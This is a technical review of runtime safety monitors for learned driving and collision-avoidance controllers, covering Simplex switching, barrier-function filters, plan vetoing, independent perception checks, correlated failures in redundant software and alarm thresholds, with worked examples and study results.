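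In the second simulation, groups of F-16s flew towards the centre of a circle. The fallback used neural networks from an early version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks were designed for encounters between two aircraft, so they were unreliable with more. The table shows how close the nearest pair came when the networks acted alone and when Black-Box Simplex enforced a separation of 1,500 feet.

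| Aircraft | Networks alone | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Unsafe | 1,500.5 ft |

The networks failed with three aircraft because the separation fell below 500 feet, which counts as a near mid-air collision. With four aircraft, they kept the aircraft safely apart but turned them much further off course than necessary.

These results are good evidence that the method can make two unreliable controllers safe when the model is right. They are weaker evidence for road vehicles, because the monitor planned for every aircraft at once, whereas a car's monitor cannot control the vehicle ahead and has to allow for whatever that vehicle might do. Computing time could also be a problem. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so one processor would need about 16 s to simulate a minute of flight for fifteen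 aircraft, much longer than the 2 s between the controllers' commands.

### Safety filters

A safety filter changes the proposed command by the smallest amount that makes it acceptable. The most common type uses a barrier function, h(x), which is zero or positive in the states the filter protects and negative everywhere else. In the running example, h can be the actual gap minus the required gap. The filter limits how quickly h may fall:

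dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so h never becomes negative. The rate depends on the command c, which means the inequality rules out some commands. If the planner proposes c₀, the filter solves

minimise ‖c − c₀‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

over the commands the car can carry out. When c₀ already satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it alone.

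Suppose both vehicles travel at 15 m/s with a gap of 30 m. The required gap is 27.8 m, so h is about 2.2 m. The planner's output is an acceleration of 2 m/s². If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, each 1 m/s² of acceleration makes h fall at about 4.6 m/s, because the required gap grows with the car's speed. With γ = 1 per second, h may fall at 2.2 m/s at most, so the filter reduces the acceleration to 0.47 m/s².

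With the same planner, the Simplex monitor accepts the 2 m/s² command at a gap of 30 m, because the next state is still recoverable, and accepts it again at the next two checks. At the fourth check, 0.3 s after the first, the car is travelling at 15.6 m/s, so the monitor rejects the command and the fallback brakes at 4 m/s². The filter gives a smoother ride but starts restricting the planner earlier.

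If the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the rate of change of h drops by a further 15 m/s and the filter must make the car brake at 2.8 m/s² or more. At h = 0 this rises to 3.2 m/s², which is within the 4 m/s² available. But the filter detects the braking only after a delay, and h may be negative by then. The half second in the required gap allows for this delay, provided the car then brakes at the full 4 m/s², as the following-distance rule requires. The inequality must also hold between checks, so a filter that runs ten times a second needs some extra margin.

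A filter's guarantee holds only if there is always a command that satisfies the inequality. If the designer had used the gap itself as h, its rate of change would be the difference between the two speeds, which braking cannot change instantly. A car closing too fast would have no acceptable command. Jäger and colleagues describe constructing a valid barrier function for a nonlinear machine with limited actuators as an open problem. They also warn that constraints can conflict and that the optimisation may fail or finish late. Near the boundary, small changes in the measurements can switch a constraint on and off. This produces chattering, a rapid alternation of commands that makes control worse and wears out the actuators.

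Predictive filters reduce the risk of having no acceptable command by optimising a short sequence of commands. The first command stays as close as possible to the planner's, and the last must leave the machine in a state that a known controller can keep safe. If the optimisation fails at the next check, the filter can carry out the rest of the previous sequence. Mehmood and colleagues discuss a related design, Contingency Model Predictive Control, which maintains a normal plan and an emergency plan that share their first command. Its own optimiser must produce both plans, whereas Black-Box Simplex accepts sequences from any controller.

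Another way to avoid abrupt switching is to blend the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as danger increases. Jäger and colleagues point out that the two commands can cancel each other. If the planner steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, the averaged command may send the vehicle straight into it.

### Vetoing candidate plans

Some systems produce several candidate plans, from one planner or several. The monitor can then reject the unsafe plans and use the best-scoring one that remains. It needs an emergency manoeuvre only when it has rejected them all, so the car can often carry on driving after a rejection. The scoring method does not have to be perfect, because a bad score can at worst lead to an inferior plan being chosen from those that passed the check.

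The guarantee depends on the check, however, and many checks only test for a collision within a fixed time. Passing such a check does not show that the plan leaves the car in a recoverable state. Suppose the monitor predicts two seconds ahead and the car, which can brake at b, approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v. The monitor first detects the collision at a distance of 2v, and the car needs v²/(2b) to stop, so the check works only at speeds up to 4b. This limit is 32 m/s with emergency braking of 8 m/s², but 16 m/s with 4 m/s². The example car, at 15 m/s with the weaker brakes, would stop with less than 2 m to spare, and a delay of 0.13 s would use up that margin. The designer can extend the prediction time or, as in Black-Box Simplex, require every plan to end with a stop that the monitor has checked.

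### How the methods compare

| Method | Computing at run time | Chattering | What the model must provide | What needs verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex switching | A short prediction and a lookup | Possible when control passes back and forth | The fallback's recoverable states | Fallback, recoverable states and switching logic |
| Run-time reachability | Heavy for nonlinear machines | Possible when control passes back and forth | Limits on every error and disturbance | Fallback, set computation and its longest running time |
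| Black-Box Simplex | A simulation or set computation at each step | Possible between new and stored sequences | The machine's motion over the whole sequence | Checking program and final safe state, but neither controller |
| Barrier filter | A small optimisation, which can be hard for some machines | Common near the boundary | How each command changes h | Barrier function and optimiser |
| Plan vetoing | A check and a score for each candidate | Possible between planners | The likely movements of others | Check and emergency manoeuvre |

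Simplex switching is probably the easiest method to defend for keeping a safe distance on a straight road, because a short formula gives the recoverable states and the monitor needs little computation at run time. Jäger and colleagues also prefer it for small computers, though they are comparing the alternatives with their own design. Keeping the fallback controller in charge for a minimum time after each switch can limit chattering, which is rapid switching back and forth between the controllers.

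A designer who wants smoother driving could put a filter in front of the Simplex monitor. The filter would make most corrections gently, and the monitor would catch any command that the filter failed to correct. The safety proof would depend only on the monitor, so engineers could change the filter without redoing the proof. If nobody can compute a machine's recoverable states in advance, Black-Box Simplex is a better choice, as long as a safe final state exists.

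### Trials on learned planners

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) was an early test in city driving. Its planner learned from 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. A rule-based layer checked whether each path it planned was physically possible, obeyed traffic rules and kept clear of the predicted positions of other road users. If a path failed, the layer generated alternatives that followed the lane, kept a distance from the vehicle ahead or stopped, and chose the one closest to the original that passed the checks.

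The baseline was the same planner without the extra layer. Both versions drove in simulations based on 80 hours of recordings that the experimenters had kept out of training. The figures are events per 1,000 miles:

| Event | Planner alone | With the rule-based layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving too passively | 213.9 | 277.0 |

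Vitelli and colleagues' layer prevented 95% of collisions, but the planner on its own was very poor. Even with the layer, there were 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, or about one every 217 miles, although they counted any approach within 5 cm as a collision. They also drove a real car with the system in San Francisco.

Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, tested plan vetoing with two much stronger planners, the rule-based PDM-Closed and FlowDrive*, which combines a neural network with some hand-written processing. The monitor rejected any plan that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds, assuming other road users kept their current velocity. It chose the higher-scoring plan from those that passed. If both failed, the car braked in a straight line at 8 m/s².

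They ran 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan, a simulation benchmark based on recorded driving, with the other vehicles reacting to the car. An ablation, in which the experimenters removed one part at a time, shows what each part contributed:

| Configuration | At-fault collisions | Driving score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with its original checks | 25 | 92.18 |
| FlowDrive* with its original checks | 25 | 92.96 |
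| Both planners, no check | 40 | 92.82 |
| PDM-Closed with the new check | 17 | 92.37 |
| FlowDrive* with the new check | 15 | 93.37 |
| Both planners with the new check | 16 | 94.18 |

The check reduced collisions from 40 to 16. Adding a second planner did not clearly reduce them further, since the differences between 15, 16 and 17 collisions are too small to mean much, but it did improve the driving score and reduce emergency braking. At least one plan failed the check in 0.70% of time steps, but both failed in only 0.12%, so in about five of every six steps with a rejection, the other plan was still usable. At ten checks a second, 0.12% would be about 43 emergency-braking steps an hour, though the benchmark's scenarios are not a sample of ordinary driving.

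Le Large and colleagues examined all 16 remaining collisions. They attribute ten to faults in the benchmark, such as scenarios that begin with the car already about to crash, and two to wrongly assigned blame. The other four came from noisy perception and the assumption that other vehicles keep their velocity. The ablation does not show why the new check did better than the original ones. The original checks worked only below 5 m/s and braked at 4.05 m/s², and the experimenters changed both at once, so some of the improvement may come from stronger braking.

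*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that corrects the final throttle, brake and steering commands. Its five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. Each rule limits either steering or acceleration, and the guard finds the command closest to the controller's original that satisfies every limit. Because no rule links steering to braking, the guard can do this by cutting each command down to its strictest limit. This makes it fast and easy to audit, but it cannot work out a combined manoeuvre such as braking while swerving.

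The researchers attached the guard to TFv6, a trained end-to-end driving network, and left the network unchanged. They used Fail2Drive, a simulation benchmark with 100 pairs of routes. Each pair presents the same hazard on the same road, once with familiar objects and once with unfamiliar ones.

| Measure | TFv6 alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar routes completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
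| Familiar routes completed cleanly | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Driving score, unfamiliar routes | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Driving score, familiar routes | 90.2 | 86.7 |

With the guard, collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with vehicles fell from 4.7% to 3.3%. In one case, the network accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the guard stopped the car because its radar channel reacts to any solid object. The car also became slower, with violations of the minimum speed rising from 72.3% of routes to 92.0% and more routes running out of time. When the planner steered into the oncoming lane, the guard could only stop the car there. The benchmark records this as a timeout, but it could be very dangerous on a real road.

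In this comparison, the figures for TFv6 alone come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, not from a new run on the same computers, so the guard may not account for all of the difference. The experimenters also did not remove the rules one at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues call the corrections "safe by construction", but that seems too strong. When a car approaches a red light at exactly the highest speed from which it can still stop, the guard's formula forbids acceleration but does not yet require braking. The car coasts for a moment and then has to brake harder than the formula assumed, so its safety depends on the spare margin in the assumed distance and braking rate.

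In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026) replace the neural planner when a risk score becomes too high. The replacement plans by optimisation and takes traffic rules into account. They report 89% fewer collisions than with the neural planner alone, in simulated scenarios where other vehicles ran red lights. However, the system received some information directly from the simulator, including the exact speeds of other vehicles, which a real car would have to estimate.

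### A neural network backed by its original table

ACAS Xu is an unusual case because a correct output is available for comparison. The system tells an aircraft whether to turn, and how sharply, to avoid another aircraft. Its designers computed the advice in advance and stored it in a lookup table. *Reluplex* (2017), which presents a program for verifying neural networks, reports that the table needs over 2 GB of memory, while networks trained to reproduce it need less than 3 MB. The smaller size is useful because aircraft computers have little memory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 512 MB for a recent flight management computer.

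The networks do not reproduce the table perfectly, and they err most often where errors do the most harm. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that one network agreed with the table at 97.76% of the points where no turn was needed, but at only 57.44% of the points where the table called for a turn. An average over the whole table would hide this difference because it would weight routine and dangerous points equally.

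In 2021, Damour and colleagues proposed a solution that Christensen and colleagues call a safety net. The designer divides the possible encounters into small boxes, each covering a range of positions and headings. A verification program then checks whether the network could give any advice in a box that the table would not give there. If the program finds a disagreement, or cannot rule one out, the designer stores the part of the table that covers that box. In flight, the system uses the table's advice if the current encounter falls in a stored box and the network's advice otherwise.

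The system therefore does not need to judge the network's output in flight, because the designer has already found every place where it might be wrong. In the 2021 study, the best networks agreed with the table about 95% of the time, and the stored parts took up only 162 kB and 39 kB. The method depends on the network having few inputs. Even with both speeds fixed and only one value for the time to conflict, there were 304,000 boxes to check. The method would be infeasible for a network that takes in camera images.

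Christensen and colleagues extended the idea to simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. They compared the network with the table at every point on a grid and stored each disagreement. The best designs had three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 nodes, and their networks matched the table at 97% or more of the points. Together, the network and the stored disagreements were almost a thousand times smaller than the table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. They are guaranteed to reproduce the table only at the grid points, which is a narrower guarantee than the earlier one because real aircraft are nearly always between those points. The full systems also have up to 10,000 times as many states, so the savings may not carry over.

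Both versions guarantee only that the system gives the same advice as the table. If the table is wrong, the aircraft will receive the wrong advice. Mehmood and colleagues note that nobody has formally proved the original calculations correct. Driving has no comparable table, so a car's monitor has to check each plan against what it can detect of the road.

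## Giving the monitor its own view of the surroundings

A monitor that applies a correct rule to wrong measurements can approve a dangerous plan. In a typical self-driving car, perception software turns raw sensor data into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. The planner uses this list to choose a path, and the simplest monitor checks it against the same list. If the software misses a pedestrian, the planner may steer at them, and the monitor will find nothing in the way. Engineers call this a common-cause failure because one fault defeats both the controller and the monitor.

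Detecting the pedestrian late can be as bad as missing them. Suppose the pedestrian is standing in the lane and the example car approaches at a steady 15 m/s. With a half-second response and braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 35.6 m to stop. If the pedestrian first appears on the list at 30 m, the car hits them at about 6.7 m/s, even though the monitor applies its rule correctly at every check. The safety proofs for Simplex and its relatives do not cover this case, because they assume that the monitor's measurements are accurate or that their errors stay within known limits.

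### Sharing perception, sensors or neither

A designer can separate the monitor's inputs from the planner's to different degrees, and more separation costs more:

| Monitor's inputs | Extra cost | What the monitor can catch | What still defeats both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's object list | Almost none | Bad plans around listed objects | Any missing, late or misplaced object |
| The same sensors, processed separately | A second perception program and the computing power to run it | Also objects that only the planner's software misses | Glare, dirt, bad calibration, hidden objects |
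| Different sensors | Hardware, calibration and maintenance | Also failures of the planner's sensors | Hidden objects, some weather, any shared power supply, clock or map |

The monitor's separate processing can be simpler than the planner's because it only has to detect that something solid is in the path, not tell a pedestrian from a rubbish bin. But it will also react to harmless things like steam, so the monitor will disagree with the planner more often.

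Running a second copy of the planner's perception software is much weaker protection. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that some fault-tolerant computers survived 82% of their software failures by running two copies of the same program on loosely connected machines. The copies were rarely in exactly the same state, so a fault that stopped one often did not stop the other. But in another experiment, programs that had failed on an input were given a slightly altered version, and their chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. If a network has never learned to recognise a person in a wheelchair, a second copy that processes the next frame will probably miss them too.

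Different sensors help most when they depend on different physics. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of aircraft instruments that estimate speed or altitude by different physical principles. In Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' simulation, the guard used radar to detect the painted wall, which a second camera might well have missed.

### What Waymo's description reveals

Waymo's December 2025 post gives some detail about where its validation signals come from. Its model has a Sensor Fusion Encoder, which combines camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects and other descriptions of the scene, and a vision-language model, which interprets camera data. Both feed a "World Decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates both the car's trajectories and the signals for validating them. Waymo says the smaller version in its cars mirrors this structure.

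The trajectories and validation signals therefore have the same sources. If the encoders miss a pedestrian, the decoder may produce a path through the pedestrian and a signal that the path is fine. But the encoders also pass on learned numerical descriptions, which may retain some trace of a pedestrian missing from the object list. The signals could still catch planning mistakes, such as a path that runs through a vehicle on the list.

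Waymo describes its onboard validation layer as separate but does not say what data it reads. The layer might use only the decoder's signals and the object list, or it might process lidar data itself. An assessor with access could ask what the layer's inputs are, then delete a pedestrian from the encoder's output and check whether the layer still rejects a path through that pedestrian.

### Why separately built programs fail together

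Two perception programs may fail on the same scenes even if the teams that built them never talked to each other. The classic evidence comes from ordinary software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities separately write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a trusted reference program.

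Twenty-three of the versions were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. If version i fails on a fraction pᵢ of inputs and failures are independent, the chance that no version fails on a given input is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). The chance that two or more fail is 1 minus this product, minus the chance that exactly one fails. If failures had been independent, two or more versions should have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed.

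About half the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at a chosen point is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several shared faults.

Knight and Leveson caution that they tested one fairly small problem and that the result might not extend to others. Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and the pair answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats the experiment with AI coding tools instead of students. Of the programs produced by 69 combinations of tool, language model and programming language, 48 passed the initial tests. At least two programs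 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. This supports the original finding, but because the problem was the same, it doesn't show whether the finding extends to other problems.

The two teams disagree about what caused the shared faults. Knight and Leveson thought that none came from flaws in the written specification. Ron and colleagues gave their tools the same specification and traced many shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of it. A perception team's labelling instructions are a similar document. If they do not say whether a person on a scooter is a pedestrian, two networks trained on the resulting labels may both handle scooter riders badly.

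Redundancy still reduced failures on average. When Ron and colleagues combined their programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average fell from 387 to 131 failures per million, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. Littlewood and colleagues report that trios of the 1986 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. The average benefit is a good reason to build a second perception program, but it does not show how reliable a particular pair will be.

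Besides requiring extra programming, using separate teams can restrict communication between engineers. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software for the 777 for this reason, because it considered communication between software and system engineers an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

### Situations that are hard for both

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) attribute shared failures to some inputs being harder than others. They define the difficulty θ(x) of an input x as the chance that a program picked at random from all those programmers might write would fail on it. For perception, x is a scene and θ(x) is the chance that a system of a given type misses the pedestrian in it.

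Suppose two teams work so separately that, for any given scene, one system's failure gives no information about the other's. The chance that both fail in scene x is then θ(x)². Averaged over all scenes, weighted by how often each occurs, this is

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product of the two failure rates, which is how often both systems would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is positive unless every scene is equally hard, so the systems fail together more often than that, even though the teams shared nothing. When one system misses a pedestrian, the scene is probably hard, so the other system is more likely to miss them too.

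Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to systems that designers deliberately build in different ways. Each type of system, A and B, has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two types tend to struggle in the same scenes, and negative if scenes that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the following example, with invented figures, the percentages are the chances of missing a pedestrian:

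| Scene | Share of encounters | Camera system | Radar system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Dark | 1% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Metal clutter at the roadside | 1% | 0.1% | 20% |

A camera system or a radar system alone misses about 2,990 pedestrians per million encounters. If failures were independent, two such systems would both miss the same pedestrian in about 9 encounters per million. Two camera systems with these figures would both miss about 401, nearly all of them in the dark. A camera system and a radar system would both miss only about 5, slightly fewer than if their failures were independent.

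A few scenes that are hard for both systems can wipe out this advantage. Suppose that in 0.1% of encounters the pedestrian is half hidden behind a parked van, and each system misses half of these pedestrians. The camera and radar systems then miss the same pedestrian in about 255 of every million encounters. A designer should look for these shared hard scenes first, because better detection in ordinary scenes would barely change the total.

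The formula also assumes that the description of the scene includes everything that could affect both systems. If the systems share a camera, a dirty lens makes both more likely to fail, so the description has to include whether the lens is dirty.

In practice, nobody can measure θ directly, because that would take many separately developed systems. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, doubt that a designer could be certain of having achieved negative covariance. They describe engineers who put the failure probabilities of a protection system's two channels at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and multiplied them to claim 1 in a million for the pair. The engineers argued that their individual estimates were cautious enough to make up for some dependence. But if the weaker channel failed every time the better one did, the pair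 would fail 1 time in 10,000, or 100 times the claimed rate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very high reliability such systems need. A calculation of the monitor's benefit therefore needs a separate term for shared failures.

### Two attempts to check perception

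In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) tested a check that processes camera images separately from the planner. A vision-language model, which takes images and produces text, wrote a "fact sheet" about each scene, listing details such as the traffic light, the gap to the vehicle ahead, the positions of other road users and the free distance (how far the car can go before it has to stop). A fixed program then rejected any of the planner's candidate paths that contradicted the sheet. The planner and the vision-language model both used front-facing cameras, so darkness or glare could affect them together.

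On a benchmark of difficult scenes, the check changed the path in 1,221 of 5,912 frames. The stated fact was correct in only 40% of those changes, judged by whether the rejected path failed the matching test in the simulator. The check raised the driving score from 41.2 to 43.6 out of 100. To test whether the facts caused this improvement, Jain and colleagues ran a control that switched to the planner's next-best path in the same frames without consulting any facts. The check scored 2.0 points higher than this control, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 4.2, so the improvement may have come partly from switching paths, regardless of the facts.

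When Jain and colleagues replaced the model's facts with exact ones from maps and annotations, the check beat its control by 3.6 points (interval 1.7 to 5.6), which is reasonable evidence that accurate facts would help. A further round of training, which they call a repair, made several kinds of fact more accurate, but the check's gain over the planner alone fell from 2.4 points to 1.2. Facts that are more accurate on average evidently do not guarantee better driving.

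Missed facts matter more for safety, because the check does nothing when the sheet leaves out a hazard. On real images before the repair, the model missed about a third of red lights and 13% of road users within 20 m. A later version of the check used only the free distance, which the repaired model estimated to within 2 m in about nine in ten groups of common scenes but only about half the groups of rare ones. This fits the idea that difficulty varies, although the study doesn't measure how often the planner and the model missed the same thing. If every path contradicted the facts, the original check let the planner's first choice through, whereas a safety monitor would need a fallback in that case.

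An earlier system, SPARQ, responds to perception failures that something else has detected. In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to estimate whether the current plan was still safe, given the position and speed of a vehicle that the perception system had missed. If it wasn't, the network picked a safer plan. This avoids braking for a missed parked car that is far from the path.

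SPARQ had a false-positive rate of 8.1% and a false-negative rate of 8.5%, and it ran about 42 times a second. Chakraborty and colleagues compared it with a reachability method that rejected any plan entering the area the missed vehicle could physically reach. The most cautious version of that method caught 99% of the most dangerous plans, but only 30% of the plans it classed as most dangerous actually were. For SPARQ, the figures were 92% and 72%.

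These figures depend on a separate perception monitor finding the missed vehicle. In the tests, the experimenters deleted vehicles from recorded scenes and gave SPARQ their true positions. If a real perception monitor found 80% of missed vehicles, and SPARQ then caught 91.5% of the unsafe plans, together they would catch only about 73%. SPARQ is also hard to verify because it is a neural network.

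### Adding measurement error to the rule

Even when the monitor detects an object, it measures the object's position and speed imperfectly. The minimum following distance of 27.8 m refers to the true gap. If the measured gap could be up to 1 m longer than the true one, the monitor has to require a measured gap of 28.8 m. For speed, the designer should put the worst values consistent with the measurements into the formula, which means the highest speed for the car itself and the lowest for the vehicle ahead. With both vehicles measured at 15 m/s, the errors add up as follows:

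| Errors the monitor allows for | Required measured gap |
|---|---|
| None | 27.8 m |
| True gap up to 1 m shorter | 28.8 m |
| Also, vehicle ahead up to 1 m/s slower | 30.7 m |
| Also, own car up to 0.2 m/s faster | 31.6 m |

Each 1 m/s of error in the car's own speed adds about 4.6 m to the required gap, compared with about 1.8 m for the same error in the speed of the vehicle ahead, because the car behind travels further before it brakes and then brakes more gently. Allowing for all three errors would reduce the number of cars a lane can carry by about 10%.

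The designer has to base these allowances on large errors, not typical ones. In Jain and colleagues' tests, the median error in the gap to the vehicle ahead was 0.5 m, so half the errors were larger. For free distance on real images, the median error was 1.0 m but the mean was 11.9 m, which implies that some estimates were far off. If gap measurements had errors like these, adding the mean error to the required gap would raise it to 39.7 m and still not cover the worst cases. The designer should also measure errors separately in difficult conditions, because an average taken mostly from clear days would make the allowance too small at night.

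Such an allowance doesn't protect a pedestrian the monitor has not detected, because there is no measured distance to adjust. The designer can reduce this risk by making the monitor require evidence that the road is clear, rather than assume it is clear when no object is detected. At 15 m/s, the example car's sensors would need to confirm that the next 41.9 m of road were empty. If fog let them confirm only 30 m, the monitor would have to hold the car to about 12 m/s. This requirement protects against a sensor that returns no data, but not against one that wrongly reports a clear road. Before its repair, Jain and colleagues' model made that mistake in 20% of the real scenes where the car had to stop.

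## Deciding when a disagreement should raise an alarm

The monitor and the learned planner will disagree too often for the car to brake every time. The designer therefore decides which disagreements raise an alarm, the signal that the car acts on. The decision depends on what the disagreement is about, how large it is and how long it lasts.

### What each kind of disagreement shows

A broken safety rule is the most direct evidence of danger, but it does not mean that a crash is about to happen. With both vehicles at 15 m/s, the example car needs a gap of 27.8 m. At 25 m it breaks the rule, but it would hit the vehicle ahead only if that vehicle braked at more than about 6.7 m/s² and the car then responded as badly as the rule allows. The car is no longer guaranteed to avoid a collision, which justifies an alarm but perhaps not the hardest possible braking.

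If the monitor's list of objects includes a pedestrian and the planner's does not, at least one list is wrong, but the difference alone doesn't show which. The plan may also be safe either way, because the pedestrian may be well clear of the car's path. A cautious designer can have the monitor check the plan against both lists and raise an alarm if the plan breaks the safety rule on either, but false objects in either list can then trigger alarms.

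*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that tries to resolve such differences before judging the plan. The system compares camera and lidar data, uses a vision-language model to assess doubtful objects, and corrects the object list. In simulation tests with a driving network called SparseDriveV2, a rule-based check of each plan cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route but also lowered the share of successful routes from 63.4% to 60.0%. When the check used the corrected list, collisions fell to 0.050 per route and successful routes rose to 74.0%. Better information reduced both kinds of error, which changing a threshold cannot do.

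A large difference between two planned paths is weaker evidence, because there is often more than one safe way to drive. *Integrating End-to-End and Modular Driving Approaches for Online Corner Case Detection* (Kaljavesi, Su and Diermeyer, 2024) tested this kind of comparison on a research car. It reversed the usual roles by having a conventional system built from separate modules drive the car while an end-to-end network planned in parallel from the same camera and lidar data.

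The steering comparison added the largest sideways distance between the two paths to the average distance. When the car passed a parked vehicle, the conventional system correctly moved out, but the network's path stayed near the middle of the lane. An alarm then would have been false. The network had learned from a simulated driver that could not steer around obstacles, which probably explains its path. The steering comparison caught no real problem in any of the tests.

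The speed comparison did better, which makes sense because two good planners may pass an obstacle on different sides but should usually agree on whether to slow down. The network rated the danger on a four-step scale, and the comparison flagged any moment when the rating worsened but the conventional system did not slow down. In one test, a partly hidden pedestrian stepped into the road, the conventional system failed to react properly and the safety driver braked. The network had detected the danger, so an alarm would have been correct.

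The evidence is thin, however, because Kaljavesi and colleagues describe individual scenes and did not count the missed problems or false alarms they mention. Their method also fails when both systems make the same mistake, which is more likely when they share sensors.

Some driving networks now write a short explanation with each path, such as "slow down for the red light", so a fourth kind of disagreement is possible, between the explanation and the path. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined whether this mismatch signals danger. They collected 150 paths with their explanations from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 in simulation and judged them by hand. A third of the explanations were unreliable, mostly because they relied on something the camera images did not support. Of the 100 paths with reliable explanations, 26 did not match the explanation. Seven of those 26 were unsafe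 (27%), compared with two of the 74 that matched (3%).

A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, but most mismatched paths were safe, and the percentages are rough because only nine paths were unsafe. Yu and colleagues also removed the unreliable explanations by hand, which a car would have to do automatically. Even a reliable explanation may not reflect how the network chose its path.

They then automated the comparison by giving a language model the explanation and the path's position relative to the lane. The most accurate version flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones. Speed is also a problem, because one large language model typically took 3.75 s per plan, by which time the planner would have produced about 37 more. A specialised model took about 0.1 s but flagged 38 of the safe paths.

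### Setting the threshold

If a monitor calculates a score, the designer has to choose the threshold for raising an alarm. *AutoAgent0*'s check scores each plan from 0 to 1 and rejects plans that score below a threshold. The score is zero if the check predicts a collision within a set time, or if the plan comes too close to a pedestrian or ends off the road. Otherwise, it is mainly a weighted average in which progress and time to collision with other vehicles each count for 5/12, and lane keeping counts for 2/12.

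The developers tried six thresholds on the same 34 simulated routes. The counts below follow from their averages:

| Threshold | Collisions | Routes that ran out of time | Successful routes | Time steps with a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 4 | 24 | 1.8% |
| 0.40 | 4 | 2 | 29 | 0.7% |
| 0.43 | 2 | 2 | 30 | 1.1% |
| 0.45 | 5 | 2 | 28 | 1.0% |
| 0.60 | 1 | 8 | 26 | 4.2% |
| 0.84 | 0 | 12 | 22 | 8.6% |

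The strictest threshold eliminated collisions, but the car failed to finish 12 of the 34 routes in time. The developers chose 0.43. The neighbouring thresholds, 0.40 and 0.45, produced four and five collisions. Such small differences could easily be chance, so the results support a threshold near 0.4 but not 0.43 in particular.

The averaging is a bigger concern than the exact threshold. A plan that fails the time-to-collision test with another vehicle can still score up to 7/12, or about 0.58, by making good progress and keeping to its lane, so a check with a threshold of 0.43 would accept it. A monitor that has to support a safety case should not let good progress offset a collision risk. The designer can prevent this by making the safety rule a separate condition that no score can override, as *AutoAgent0* does for pedestrians, and using the threshold only for less serious defects.

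The right threshold also depends on what the alarm will trigger. In Yu and colleagues' study, the language model scored each match from 1 to 5. When only a score of 1 raised an alarm, 77% to 88% of alarms were correct, depending on the model, but the monitor caught only 27% to 42% of the mismatches. The researchers suggest this setting for disruptive responses, such as a fallback manoeuvre. When any score below 5 raised an alarm, the monitor caught at least 92% of mismatches, but more than half of its alarms were wrong. The researchers consider this acceptable only for a response that doesn't disrupt driving, such as logging the plan for later review. Neither setting would be good enough for a car that relied on this monitor alone.

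### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms if real hazards are rare enough. Suppose that the learned planner would cause one accident per 100,000 km without a monitor. The monitor's coverage, the share of such accidents it prevents, is 0.9, and it raises 100 false alarms over the same distance. The share of alarms that are real is then

0.9 / (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%

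Perfect coverage would raise this only to 1.0%. Reducing the false alarms has a much larger effect:

| False alarms per 100,000 km | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 8% |
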